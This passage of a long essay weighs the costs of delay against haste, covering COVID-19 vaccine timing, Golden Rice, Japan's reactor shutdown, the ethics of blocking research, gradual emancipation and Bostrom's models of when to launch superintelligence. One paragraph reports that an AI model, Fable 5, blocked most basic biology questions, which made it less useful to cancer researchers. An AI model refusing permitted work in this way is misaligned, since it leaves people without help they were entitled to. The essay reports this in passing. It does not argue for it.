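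Both numbers depend on how people would have behaved without a vaccine. Watson and colleagues kept each country's pattern of contact the same in the model runs with and without vaccines. Many rich countries reopened in 2021 because most adults had been vaccinated, so in the run without vaccines, unprotected people return to offices and restaurants on the same dates. Without vaccines, many governments would have kept restrictions, and many people would have stayed at home. The estimate therefore includes some deaths that people would have avoided by living under restrictions for another year.

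In *Global estimates of lives and life-years saved by COVID-19 vaccination*, Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues estimate a much smaller total of 2.5 million lives saved by October 2024. About 1.1 million of these were saved before the Omicron variant spread at the end of 2021, less than a tenth of even the lower Watson figure. They assume that the virus was less deadly and the vaccines less effective, and that without vaccination only a fifth of the people in question would have caught the virus by November 2021. This last number is a guess, as is Watson's, because nobody could observe what would have happened without vaccination. They also estimate that each person saved gained under six years of life on average, because 90 percent were 60 or older and many were already ill.

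A delay moves the whole vaccination campaign, including its slow start, and its effect depends on when the epidemic's waves come. Dividing 19.8 million by twelve, which gives 1.65 million, is therefore not a reliable way to estimate the lives a month's delay would have lost. Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, modelled a campaign that began 232 days sooner, in April 2020. In the model, it saved another 8.33 million people by the end of 2021, or about 1.1 million for each month gained, and more than half of them lived in lower-middle-income countries. If governments had also lifted restrictions sooner, the gain would have been 5.76 million lives, or about 750,000 a month.

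Nobody could have tested a vaccine by April 2020 with the methods of the time, so caution did not cause these deaths. *Vaccines at Velocity* (Więcek, Johnston and colleagues, 2023) studied more realistic speedups of 30 to 90 days in two countries.

| Deaths avoided by an earlier start | 30 days earlier | 90 days earlier |
|---|---|---|
| United States, up to July 2021 | 53,000 | 130,000 |
| United States, up to January 2022 | 45,000 | 65,000 |
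| United Kingdom, up to July 2021 | 10,000 | 48,000 |
| United Kingdom, up to January 2022 | 8,000 | 65,000 |

In Britain, starting vaccination 90 days earlier would have saved nearly five times as many lives by July as starting 30 days earlier. Cases were already rising fast when vaccination began, so a 30-day head start would have protected few people before the peak. In the United States, half the benefit of starting 90 days earlier would have disappeared by the following January, because people vaccinated earlier would also have lost their protection earlier, and some would have died in the next wave.

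So the number of lives lost to a month's delay varies, even for one vaccine in one pandemic. These studies also support one another less than they seem to, because all of them except Ioannidis's use versions of the same model. If Ioannidis's team is closer to the truth, a month's delay led to well under 100,000 deaths worldwide rather than a million.

Więcek's team argues that spending more money, rather than taking more risk, could have saved some of the time. In autumn 2020 the FDA wanted two months of safety data after the second dose for most trial volunteers. Companies could have collected the same data about three months earlier by starting large trials sooner. In the team's hypothetical example, spending $100 million for a small chance of earlier approval would save 3,300 lives on average, or about $30,000 a life (the paper prints $300, apparently a division error). But if people had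 trusted a faster vaccine less and 10 percent fewer had taken it, having it 30 days earlier would have saved 40,000 American lives instead of 53,000.

People also died waiting for vaccines that regulators had already approved. Watson and colleagues estimate that another 600,000 people would have lived if every country had vaccinated 40 percent of its people by the end of 2021, as the World Health Organization wanted. In the poorest countries, this would have more than doubled the number of people the vaccines saved.

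### Golden Rice in India

Scientists engineered Golden Rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who get too little vitamin A can go blind and are more likely to die of infections such as measles. The inventors announced the rice in 2000, but by 2014 no country had let farmers grow it commercially. Campaigners against genetically modified crops had fought it throughout.

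In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years over a decade because of the delay in approving Golden Rice. In their model, a government approves the rice only when the benefits exceed the costs by enough to make up for losing the option to wait. Since India did not approve it, they infer that the government perceived costs of at least $199 million a year, which they interpret as a measure of the opponents' power.

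The model, however, would produce the same result whatever the reason for India's delay, even if the rice was not ready. The 2000 version contained little beta-carotene, and one with far more did not appear until 2005. Haritha Bollinedi and colleagues (2017) reported that when Indian breeders crossed an improved line into Swarna, one of the country's most popular varieties, the plants were stunted and pale and yielded badly. The inserted DNA had disrupted one of the rice's own genes, so approval in 2005 would not have given farmers a crop worth planting.

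Supporters answer that the rice might have been ready much sooner if regulators had not made field trials so slow and expensive. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blamed regulation for much of the lost time. This argument has some merit, and political opposition has mattered elsewhere. The Philippines approved commercial growing in 2021, and a court revoked the approval in 2024. But no one knows how much of India's delay politics caused, and the 1.4 million figure is in effect calculated as if politics caused all of it.

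The benefit is uncertain too. Alexander Stein, H. P. S. Sachdev and Matin Qaim (2006) estimated that Golden Rice, once widely eaten, would save India between 200,000 and 1.4 million years of healthy life annually, depending largely on how many people eat it and how much of the vitamin their bodies absorb. Wesseler and Zilberman's total for ten years is no higher than the top of that range for a single year, so it is reasonable if the rice works as hoped. It may be too low, since a ten-year delay eventually means losing ten years of the benefit the rice would bring once widely eaten. But if better diets or cheap vitamin A capsules end the deficiency first, most of that loss never occurs.

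### Japan's reactors

After the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident in March 2011, Japan gradually shut down all its other reactors and burned more imported fossil fuel instead. Electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi examined whether people had died because they could no longer afford to heat their homes.

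Regions had relied on nuclear power to different degrees, so their electricity prices rose by different amounts. The three economists used these differences to estimate how much higher prices reduced electricity use, and how many more people died in very cold weather as a result. They found at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014 in 21 cities with 28 percent of the population. If the rate was the same in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,600. For comparison, they cite a projection that the accident's radiation will eventually kill 130 people, and an estimate that the evacuation killed 1,232.

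This comparison does not settle whether the shutdown was a mistake, although it makes the shutdown look worse than the accident. The people who died in the evacuation would have died whether or not the other reactors kept running. The shutdown could only prevent another accident, so the 4,600 deaths should be compared with the chance of a second disaster multiplied by its toll. If a second disaster would have killed 2,000 people, the shutdown would not have been justified on this measure alone, even if that disaster were certain. If it might have killed 100,000, a 5 percent chance would have been enough. The study estimates neither the chance nor the toll.

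Its estimate of the harm also has gaps. The government was urging people to save electricity at the same time, which makes it harder to blame prices alone. Some of those who died in the cold were probably frail and had little time left. But the 1,280 deaths don't include people who died from breathing smoke from the additional fossil fuel.

### When was each error worse, and whose deaths did people notice?

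Delay did the most harm when a deadly disease was spreading fast and an effective vaccine was nearly ready, as in the winter of 2020. Haste did the most harm with the sedative thalidomide and the painkiller Vioxx. Insomnia and arthritis pain were unlikely to kill patients soon, and doctors had other drugs for both. People who waited another year for either drug would have lost a little comfort, while those who took it too soon risked their own life or their child's. Whether to wait for a new product therefore depends less on how good it is than on how badly off people are without it.

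Critics of regulation often argue that officials will get this balance wrong because they fear only one of the errors. The victims of a dangerous drug can be identified and can sue, whereas people who die because a good drug was delayed look like any other victims of their disease, and their families may never learn that a treatment existed. Thalidomide changed American law within a year, but Peltzman's estimate of the cost of that law, like similar attempts in the 1970s, met an "exceedingly chilly reception", according to an essay of the time on the Cato Institute's site.

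The victims of haste are often easier to see than the victims of delay, but not always. Thalidomide's victims were conspicuous because the limb defects it caused were otherwise very rare. Paralysis from Cutter's vaccine often began in the injected arm. But Vioxx caused heart attacks, which are common, and it stayed on sale for five years before Merck withdrew it. Its victims were as hard to pick out as the Japanese who died in cold homes. The harm from either error is easier to see when it is unusual and comes soon after its cause than when it adds a few percent to a common cause of death.

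People waiting for a drug can also draw attention to themselves, if they know what they are waiting for. In October 1988, AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. Officials can also approve drugs too quickly, as NBER's summary of the work on December approvals suggests. Their superiors can count approvals immediately, while side effects appear years later, when someone else may be in charge. An official may be too cautious about a drug that could cause a scandal and too quick to approve an ordinary one in the last week of December.

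In all these cases, people could withdraw or restart the product, and nobody disputed its purpose. Merck could take Vioxx off the shelves, and Japan could switch its reactors back on. Everyone agreed that fewer deaths from polio would be good, so researchers had only to count them. A change to a whole way of life, such as the end of ageing, would leave no untreated group for comparison and might be irreversible. To measure the harm done by delaying it, people would also have to decide how good the new life was, which gradualists think people today are badly placed to judge.

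## Is delaying a cure as bad as causing the deaths?

Counting the deaths that follow a delay doesn't settle who is to blame for them. Suppose a disease kills 100,000 people a year. The philosopher Julian Savulescu writes in *Should bioethics "get out of the way of research"?* (2015) that another 100,000 people die for every year someone holds up the cure, although "we just cannot see whose lives" are lost. He thinks whoever causes the delay is responsible for those deaths. He has used the same argument to defend research on stem cells from human embryos, which many governments restricted because collecting the cells destroys the embryo.

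Savulescu was defending the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had just told bioethicists in the *Boston Globe* to "get out of the way". Pinker argued that even a year's delay in an effective treatment could mean death or disability for millions, while the dangers critics see in new biotechnology are mostly speculative. Neither of them wanted to abolish ethical review, but Savulescu thinks that, besides slowing research, it often fails to protect people. Jesse Gelsinger, who died in a gene therapy trial in 1999, had a mild form of his disease. Savulescu argues that the researchers should instead have enrolled babies with the lethal form, who had much less to lose.

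In *Scientific Research Is a Moral Duty*, the philosopher John Harris (2005) had given the argument a more general basis. He says that people who fail to prevent serious harm, when they could do so at a reasonable burden to themselves, accept responsibility for it. Since medical research prevents serious harm, he argues, people ought to support it with money and votes, and sometimes by volunteering as subjects.

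The investor Marc Andreessen made the strongest accusation in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), where he wrote that people will die if AI is slowed at all, and called deaths that the missing AI would have prevented "a form of murder". The Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, an introduction to an interview with a sceptical physician, describes a milder version, in which people who slow AI are "essentially letting people die". Murder is a very different accusation from letting people die, but both depend on the assumption that slower AI would delay cures.

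### Is medical progress optional?

The philosopher Hans Jonas gave an influential reply before any of these arguments were made. In a 1969 essay on medical experiments, he wrote that "progress is an optional goal, not an unconditional commitment", and that there is nothing sacred about its speed. He granted that slower progress is terrible for people whose disease remains incurable, but he thought a society could keep flourishing while cancer and heart disease killed people at the usual rate. He thought it would be in real danger if pursuing cures eroded its moral values.

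In *What Price Better Health?* (2003), Daniel Callahan, a founder of the Hastings Center bioethics institute, criticised what he called the research imperative, especially when people use the promise of cures to override other moral concerns. He valued medical research but denied that society owes its members an endless war on death. Research also competes for money with schools and ordinary health care.

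In *Curing cancer won't redeem AI*, Teslo (2026) argues that people mainly fear AI will take away their agency and purpose, and that a cure for cancer wouldn't give these back.

The Tuskegee study, which was still running when Jonas wrote, shows what he feared. From 1932 to 1972, American researchers left 412 poor black men with syphilis untreated to watch the disease develop, even after they knew penicillin worked. They put knowledge ahead of the men's lives, but they did it by withholding a cure, so Harris can cite the study too. He cites it as a reason people are right to be suspicious of medical research.

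Jonas shows at most that a society can survive slow progress, even though some patients will die because of it. His argument also applies only where speed would damage moral values, so it strongly supports refusing to experiment on people without their consent but gives little reason to let a committee take six months to settle the wording of a leaflet.

### Killing, letting die and blocking a rescue

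Chan and Harris (2008), in *Free Riders and Pious Sons*, say that failing to prevent harm is as bad as causing it, since the harm happens either way. If so, it is hard to see why a surgeon shouldn't kill one healthy person and use the organs to save five. Harris has defended a lottery to choose such donors.

The Oxford blog Practical Ethics calls the surgeon case a "dirty example" because people bring other beliefs to it, such as that doctors must never kill their patients. In its cleaner example, everyone will catch an infection that kills five people in six, and doctors can save those five only by draining the blood of the sixth, who would have recovered. This policy raises everyone's chance of surviving from one in six to five in six. Killing looks much less monstrous here, though mostly because everyone might have agreed to the policy beforehand.

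Most people still believe that killing is worse than failing to save. If they are wrong, Andreessen's accusation of murder applies far more widely than he suggests. An investor who buys a yacht instead of funding a promising trial would also be a murderer, because failing to bring a cure forward by a year loses as many lives as delaying it by a year.

*Participation in biomedical research is an imperfect moral duty* argues that Harris has established only a duty that leaves people free to choose when and how they help. Iain Brassington, in *John Harris' argument for a duty to research*, points out that people can save lives in other ways, such as by paying for food or existing medicine. Chan and Harris reply that competing duties don't cancel each other. That is true, but someone who gives what they can to famine relief has a good excuse for not also funding cancer research.

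People who stop others from doing research can't excuse themselves by saying that helping would be too dangerous or too expensive. Chan and Harris describe a beach where every visitor has paid for a lifeguard, but the lifeguard has wandered off and a swimmer is drowning. They argue that having paid doesn't excuse the visitors from helping, though they accept that a visitor who can't swim has less of a duty to help. Someone who locks the boathouse while a strong swimmer is running to fetch the rescue boat can't plead danger or expense, because they only had to leave the door unlocked.

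The philosopher Matthew Hanser argued in 1999 that preventing people from being saved is distinct from both killing and letting die. Stem-cell policy shows why this distinction is useful. In 2001 the United States limited federal funding for embryonic stem-cell research but left private research legal. American taxpayers who objected to the research could say they were only declining to pay for something they thought wrong. Germany made it a crime to take the cells from embryos, which also stopped scientists and donors who were willing to do the work at their own expense.

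An AI company that slows its own research is roughly like the American taxpayers. A law that slows every company is more like the German ban, so Andreessen's complaint is stronger against the law than against the company.

Blocking a rescue can be right. A police officer might stop an ambulance from racing through a crowded market and send it on a detour. Suppose the detour lowers the patient's chance of survival by 50 percentage points, while the direct route has a one in four chance of killing three shoppers. On average, stopping the ambulance loses 0.5 lives and saves 0.75, so the officer is right to stop it. If the chance of an accident were only one in ten, stopping the ambulance would save 0.3 lives on average, fewer than the 0.5 lost. Stopping it would then be a terrible mistake, but nobody would call it murder, because the officer was trying to keep people alive.

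The accusation against people who slow research depends heavily on whether the danger they cite is real, and people who make the accusation often skip that question. The New Atlantis' *The Stem Cell Debates* recalls an American senator who wondered whether his mother would still be suffering from Alzheimer's disease if research had begun years earlier. His opponents had never denied that relieving her suffering would be good, but they thought the research killed human beings, and he hadn't addressed that objection.

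New Humanist's *Ethics of the embryo* argues that only "real and present" dangers could justify delaying stem-cell research. That may be a fair rule for laboratory work that scientists can stop at any time, but it works badly when people would have to be injured to prove the danger, and worse when nobody could undo the harm. By the same standard, Frances Kelsey should have approved thalidomide, because in 1960 she had no proof that it caused birth defects, even though the evidence of its safety was poor.

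### Patients nobody can name

Rescuers will spend millions to reach one trapped miner, while mine owners may refuse to spend as much on roof supports that would save several. If enough miners work under unsupported roofs, more of them will die than the one man the rescuers saved, even if the risk to each is small. One defence of the difference in spending is that the trapped man will almost certainly die without help, while each of his colleagues will probably survive, but the families of those who die will grieve no less if nobody knew who the victims would be when the owner decided.

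Victims of delay are often less anonymous than this comparison implies. Doctors know the names of most people with pulmonary fibrosis, though they can't tell which patients an earlier drug would have saved.

A harder problem is whether anyone can have a claim to a cure that does not exist yet. Chan and Harris imagine someone putting into a reservoir a poison that will become active in two hundred years. The poisoner would kill only people who are not yet born, but would plainly wrong them. They conclude that people have as much reason to help future patients as to help present ones.

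The poison example doesn't support that conclusion very well, because the poison takes away clean water that people would otherwise have had, while a chemist who retires early takes nothing from anyone. Jonas held that our descendants have a right to an unplundered planet but not to new miracle cures. He wrote that we do them no wrong if arthritis is still incurable when they arrive, "unless by sheer neglect".

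Patients have a much stronger claim once a treatment exists. In the 1980s, doctors running the ISIS-2 trial gave some heart-attack patients the clot-dissolving drug streptokinase and others a placebo. Pooled results from earlier trials had already suggested that such drugs cut deaths by about a fifth. The trial went on, partly to persuade other doctors, and 238 more patients died without streptokinase than with it. Patients given the placebo could have complained that their hospital had a drug that probably worked.

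People who need an undiscovered cure can justly complain if someone without a good reason stopped scientists from looking for it, even though no one withheld an existing cure from them. Their complaint is weaker than the heart patients', and it doesn't require a right to miracle cures. It is strongest against people to whom the duty to help is hardest to apply, such as officials who could have let the work continue without spending anything.

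### The reversal test

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Ord proposed a way to detect when people oppose change because of status quo bias, a preference for what they are used to. Anyone who thinks that increasing something would be bad should say whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present amount is about right. If they can't, they may be biased. Bostrom and Ord were discussing whether to enhance human intelligence, but people can apply the same test to the speed of change.

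Gradualists who want AI to slow down pass the test easily because they openly say today's pace is too fast. Andreessen also passes, since he wants to go faster. The test is harder for people who oppose any speeding up of medicine but would be horrified by a proposal to slow it down.

They can answer that change has transition costs. Bostrom and Ord allow this reply in principle, but note that such costs usually occur once, while the benefits of an improvement last. The costs of rapid change, however, continue for as long as the change does, and they can rise sharply once people can't keep up. In the enclosure example, the best pace was the one at which the cloth trade could employ the displaced families. A faster pace left some of them without a living, and a slower one delayed the improvement without helping anyone.

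This answer shows that there can be a best pace, but not that today's pace is the best. A defender of the present pace would have to identify what limits adjustment now, as the cloth trade once did, and show that change is happening at about that limit. The best pace also changes only when the limit changes. Someone who thought AI was advancing at the right speed in 2022, and still thinks so now that it is advancing faster, must believe that schools, courts and regulators can now adapt faster too.

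A thought experiment helps to show whether people favor today's pace of AI research after careful thought or out of habit. If a chip shortage were about to halve that pace and governments could cheaply prevent it, people who sincerely think the pace is right should want them to. If they would rather let the shortage happen, they are gradualists who want a slower pace.

### A researcher who could benefit from a cure

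Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses AI to study medicine. She carries a mutation that gives her a one in four chance of breast cancer by age 40. Her mother, who has the same mutation, developed breast cancer at 45. In June 2026, Pierson explained why she hoped AI would be delayed in an Atlantic article, *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast*. She was 35, and surgeons had removed her ovaries a few weeks earlier. Amodei, who mentored her when she was a student, has predicted that AI could reduce cancer deaths by 95 percent.

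Pierson doubts that AI will cure cancer soon. An AI can play chess against itself without limit, but data about cancer come from slow experiments and from patients, on whom researchers can't experiment freely. She also thinks scientists haven't made full use of the AI they already have. She would still welcome more powerful AI if curing cancer were its only effect, but she objects that everything else it affects is changing too quickly for institutions to cope. She cites Anthropic's release of its Fable 5 model that month. The company blocked most basic biology questions for fear of bioweapons, which made the model less useful for cancer research than weaker ones. Days later, the government barred foreigners from using it and Anthropic shut it down.

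According to AI Brief's *AI professor argues cancer promise does not justify rushing frontier AI* (2026), Pierson would wait longer for medical gains if the delay gave society time to deal with problems such as inequality, surveillance and AI in warfare.

Her essay undermines the suggestion that only healthy people favour slowing down. But it is weaker evidence that waiting is worth the harm to patients, because she thinks AI is unlikely to cure cancer in time to help her and so expects to lose little by waiting. People who expect faster cures can accept her point about experiments and still disagree with her about waiting. In the discussion under *The costs of caution*, an online post about how slowing AI would harm patients, one reader agreed that trials and manufacturing would limit how quickly AI could improve medicine, but thought it could still move medicine forward by a century.

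A harder test of Pierson's view would be to suppose that Amodei is right and that Pierson would probably die as a result of a two-year slowdown. She might still choose the slowdown, but a patient with only months to live might not.

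## Who pays for waiting, and may others ask it of them?

Pierson can accept a delay for herself, but a patient with months to live must bear whatever delay other people choose. Some of the fiercest attacks on imposed waiting came from opponents of slavery, who heard reformers ask enslaved people to be patient while their owners adjusted.

### Gradual emancipation

On 1 March 1780, Pennsylvania passed the first American law to end slavery gradually. Under its terms, set out in the Pennsylvania Historical and Museum Commission's *An Act for the Gradual Abolition of Slavery*, anyone whose owner registered them in time stayed a slave for life. Children born to enslaved mothers after it passed had to serve the mother's owner until they were 28. A child born that February might never be free, while one born in April would go free in 1808. The state had 3,737 slaves in 1790, 795 in 1810 and still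 64 in 1840. The economist Jenny Bourne writes that most other northern states also chose gradual emancipation.

Fogel and Engerman (1974), in *Time on the Cross*, show how little such laws took from owners. The laws freed no one already enslaved, so owners lost only the value of women's future children, which made up about 10 percent of a woman's price. Women accounted for 43 percent of the value of all slaves, so losing all the value of future children meant losing 0.10 × 0.43, or 4.3 percent, of what an owner's slaves were worth. Owners lost all of that value if the law freed the children at about 26, because by then the children's unpaid work had just repaid the expense of raising them. Pennsylvania freed them at 28, and Fogel and Engerman cite an estimate that owners there lost at most 3.7 percent. The age of 26 comes from southern data for about 1850, so it is only a rough guide to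 Pennsylvania in 1780.

The children paid for most of their own emancipation through their service. The historian Paul Finkelman, in Milestone Documents' *Pennsylvania*, calls the law valiant and mostly successful, but thinks the service lasted far too long and that masters profited too much from it.

Some people never got the freedom the northern laws promised. Fogel and Engerman point out that owners had a reason to overwork servants they would soon lose. They also think many owners sold slaves to the South before those slaves could go free. New York's black population grew by about 25 percent a decade between 1790 and 1810, then shrank by 2.4 percent in the 1810s, while the South's grew by 30 percent. Free people moving away could explain part of the change.

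### Heyrick and King against waiting

In 1824 leading British abolitionists were asking Parliament for gradual emancipation in the West Indies. The Leicester campaigner Elizabeth Heyrick, in *Immediate, Not Gradual Abolition*, objected that their latest proposals would free only the slaves' descendants. She thought relief should go first to the people who had suffered most, and that sympathy for their "unborn progeny" distracted from them. She also warned that a long timetable would weaken the campaign, because people who got used to the idea of gradual emancipation would drift into "gradual indifference to emancipation itself".

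Gradualists replied that sudden freedom would harm people unprepared for it, as a banquet can kill a starving man. Heyrick answered that nobody rescues a person from a robber or a tiger gradually. If slavery had left people unready for freedom, more slavery would not prepare them. This is a good reply to anyone who recommends waiting without saying what will improve in the meantime.

She also had evidence from the abolitionist Thomas Clarkson, who had studied more than 500,000 freed people, many of them freed suddenly, and reported no revenge and no refusal to work. His report was too favorable, because in Saint-Domingue (now Haiti), where most of them lived, the authorities had forced many to stay on the plantations.

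Parliament chose gradual emancipation anyway. From August 1834 it freed young children in most of its slave colonies and made the other slaves "apprentices", who had to work most of the week for their former owners without pay. Field workers were to serve for six years and others for four. Parliament paid the owners £20 million in compensation and the slaves nothing, although Heyrick had argued that any compensation should go first to the slaves, for their years of unpaid labour.

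Antigua skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone at once, without the disorder that planters had predicted. Elsewhere, reports of floggings turned the British public against apprenticeship, and it ended for everyone in 1838. A gradualist could count this as a success for the method, because people saw that the first stage was bad and cut it short, but by then the apprentices had done four years of forced work.

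A weak point in Heyrick's argument is that an immediate law might not have passed. She said that asking for less gained nothing, because gradual emancipation made the planters just as angry. But in Pennsylvania it may have been what got a law passed at all. The gradual act passed by only 34 votes to 21, and opponents tried to repeal it a year later.

Martin Luther King (1963) faced a similar demand for patience from white clergymen, who called his protests against segregation in Birmingham, Alabama, untimely. King, who had been jailed for leading the protests, replied that he had never joined a campaign that was "well timed" in the view of people who had not suffered from segregation, and that "wait" had almost always meant "never". He compared the word to thalidomide, because it calmed people briefly but did terrible harm later. He wrote that people who had never felt the "stinging darts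 of segregation" perhaps found it easy to recommend waiting.

Heyrick and King had good reason to suspect people who advise patience without having to practise it. Such people easily underestimate how bad the waiting is. Their advice may still be right, and some people who advise patience do suffer from the delay themselves, as Pierson does. Bostrom sees a similar danger if the people who decide when to launch superintelligence are never very old or very sick, because they and their successors would always have personal reasons to wait a few more decades. Personal interest can also favour haste, since a developer who expects profit or glory may find it easy to accept risks to everyone else.

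### Where the comparison with slavery fails

Ending slavery meant stopping a known wrong. Everyone could see the alternative, because free people lived all around, whereas nobody has yet lived with superintelligence or without ageing. A slave also had a claim against the person who held him, but people who are growing old usually have no one to blame for it.

The two cases also differ in who bears the risk. If emancipation had gone badly, it would have hurt mainly the owners, who had no right to what they were losing, and the freed people, who wanted to take the risk. A disastrous launch of superintelligence would kill many people who had done no wrong and never wanted the launch.

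But defenders of slavery did say that freedom was dangerous. According to Heyrick, they had raised the same alarm about forty years earlier, when reformers tried to let more air into the holds of slave ships. So nobody should take a claim of danger on trust. Heyrick could answer it by pointing to places where emancipation had already happened. People can't try out superintelligence in one place first, because a system powerful enough for a real test might not stay there.

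King's complaint applies much more directly to people who lack money or an existing medicine, since others already know how to help them.

### Priority to the worse off

Bostrom argues that the best launch date for superintelligence, judged by self-interest, varies from person to person. It is earlier for old and sick people, who may die before a later launch, and for people whose lives are going badly, who have less to lose if the launch goes wrong.

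Suppose a launch today has a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and ten more years of safety work would cut that to 5 percent. Over those ten years, a frail old person has a 70 percent chance of dying of something else, and a child has a 2 percent chance.

| Chance of living to see a successful launch | Launch now | Launch in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Frail old person | 80% | 28.5% |
| Child | 80% | 93% |

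In a group of nine children and one old person, waiting raises the expected number who see a successful launch from 8 to about 8.7, so a planner who counts everyone equally will wait. But many people think a benefit matters more when it goes to someone worse off, a view called prioritarianism. If the planner gives the old person's interests more than about 2.3 times the weight of a child's, launching now is better. This is why Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worse off shortens the best delay.

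Bostrom argues that people in poor countries also have less time to wait, because although they are younger on average, they die younger. The gap in life expectancy at birth between the richest and poorest countries can exceed 25 years. It narrows a lot when one counts the years people have left at their present ages, but he says it still favors rich countries.

A bigger problem for his argument is that the benefits might not reach the poor in time. COVID-19 vaccines reached the poorest countries late, and medicine developed by superintelligence might too, while a fatal AI accident would affect them immediately. Bostrom notes that citizens of the leading country might benefit more, but treats the issue as outside the scope of his paper. If the poor got the new medicine twenty years after everyone else, they would have much less to gain from an early launch.

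People also care about one another. A grandmother might want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but her grandchildren might want an earlier one for hers. Bostrom guesses that these wishes roughly cancel out.

### How long a life is long enough?

Giving priority to the worse off requires a way to tell who they are, and length of life is an obvious factor. Bostrom considers four ways of counting it.

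| What makes a person worse off | Who gets priority | Effect on the best delay |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer years left to live | The old and the sick | Shorter |
| Fewer years lived so far | The young | Longer |
| A shorter life in total | In rich countries, mostly older people | Shorter there, unclear in poor countries |
| Not having reached about 70 (the "full cup" view) | The young | Considerably longer |

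He rejects counting only the years lived so far. Imagine a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. It seems wrong to prefer the 10-year-old, since both face the same length of life.

Counting the total years a person lives avoids this mistake. In rich countries, people now around 80 can expect the shortest lives overall, because children will benefit from decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most children will. The pattern is more complicated in poor countries, where many infants die.

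On the full cup view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that age adds little. Superintelligence would then be worth less, because much of its potential benefit comes from very long lives. Old people would have little to gain from it, and young people would be risking the decades they still need for a full life.

Bostrom thinks this view confuses age with what usually comes with it, such as pain, loneliness and failing abilities. If medicine restored people's youth and their friends were still alive, it is hard to see why their years after 70 should be worth less. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a year of life for excellent health, and the people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live. Survivors who answered again a year later would give up even less.

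This is a convincing reply to the claim that later years are worth little, but there is still a case for favouring the young. Suppose one dose would give 50 healthy years to either a 25-year-old or an 85-year-old, and both will otherwise die tomorrow. The 85-year-old might enjoy those years as much, yet many people would still give the dose to the 25-year-old, who has had so much less life. Counting each person's total years of life also favours the 25-year-old.

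It also matters whether one counts the lifespans people can expect or the ones they end up with. Bostrom ranks people by how long they would live without superintelligence, so today's children in rich countries count as well off. But if a launch kills everyone, a five-year-old will have lived only five years, far fewer than an 85-year-old who died waiting. A planner who gives extra weight to the shortest lives that actually result would worry much more about a hasty launch and would wait longer than Bostrom's ranking suggests.

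### Risk without consent

In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence at once beats never launching it as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 percent, because even a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years of life is worth more on average than 40 certain years. Children cannot agree to such a gamble, and many adults who are content with their lives would refuse it. No decent hospital would operate on an unwilling patient at those odds, even if surgery offered more years of life on average.

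Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His later models allow for such caution, but each applies the same degree of it to everyone, so none accounts separately for a person who would refuse the gamble at almost any odds.

Doctors sometimes treat people without consent because they expect the treatment to help, as when someone arrives unconscious and will die without surgery. They may do so because they can't ask the patient and have no time to wait. Governments can ask the public about superintelligence, and most people alive today can wait a few years for it.

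Expected benefit is also a better substitute for consent when everyone would have had reason to agree beforehand, as in the infection example. In the launch example, the children would have no reason to agree, because going ahead now instead of in ten years lowers each child's chance from 93 to 80 percent while raising the old person's from 28.5 to 80.

Consent can't mean that every person has a veto, or one objector could ban cars. People put up with danger from other drivers partly because the danger is small and they use the roads too. Voters can also change the rules, and insurance pays people who get hurt. A serious risk of extinction is different because nobody would be left afterward to change the rules or receive the money. A pause lacks unanimous consent too, since many dying patients would vote against it, but most people would still be alive to reconsider it.

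Bostrom's comparison of humanity to a heart patient is imperfect. The patient decides for himself whether and when to have surgery, and his surgeon can usually tell him how similar operations have gone. But superintelligence would arrive on the same day for an 85-year-old and a healthy 8-year-old. Ageing, the condition to be treated, will probably not kill the child for another seventy years or so, which leaves plenty of time to develop a safer treatment.

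The patient's death also leaves the rest of the world intact. If 8.2 billion people each had a separate operation with a 10 percent death rate, about 820 million would die and the others would carry on. One shared operation with a 10 percent chance of killing everyone might leave no survivors. Few people would think the two equally bad, even though they are equal on a simple count of expected deaths.

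### What gradualists could offer

Gradualists who ask others to wait can reduce the unfairness by compensating them. Compensation works best for poverty, because money can replace much of what a poor family loses when growth comes later. A rich country that slowed AI without increasing its aid would leave poor people abroad to bear some of the losses from a decision they had no say in. Money can't compensate someone who dies waiting for a cure, so it has to be spent on patients while they are alive, for example to pay for existing treatments and good care.

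Dying patients could also have earlier access to experimental drugs. The FDA already lets some seriously ill people take them outside trials when they have no good alternative. If the drug turns out to be harmful, it harms someone who chose to take it. Earlier access wouldn't help people whose cure hasn't been discovered, and nobody could launch a superintelligence that affected only the patients who consented.

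Giving the public a say over the pace of change would partly answer the complaint about consent, but an ordinary vote would favour the healthy. Fewer than 1 percent of people die in any given year, so everyone else can easily outvote them, and children can't vote at all. Patients and people from poor countries would need their own seats on whatever body sets the pace, and someone would have to represent children. People without votes have influenced such decisions before. According to Milestone Documents, the attempt to repeal or weaken Pennsylvania's gradual emancipation law in 1781 failed partly because black Pennsylvanians petitioned and protested against it.

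## Does the size of the universe make delay a great loss?

The largest estimates of the loss from delay concern people who would never exist because of it. Unlike the patients and poor families whom delay harms, they can't protest. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, and distant galaxies keep moving out of reach. Astronomical waste is the value lost while the resources of the reachable universe go unused because humanity has put off expanding into space. This loss counts in full only on the impersonal view, which gives weight to people who may never exist.

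### Bostrom's estimate

In 2003 Bostrom estimated the waste for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He asked how many minds its stars could support at once if computers powered by starlight simulated human brains. He took the supercluster to contain about 10¹³ stars. Engineers had sketched planet-sized computers that could use a star's output to perform about 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs perhaps 10¹⁷. So the number of minds is

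10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸.

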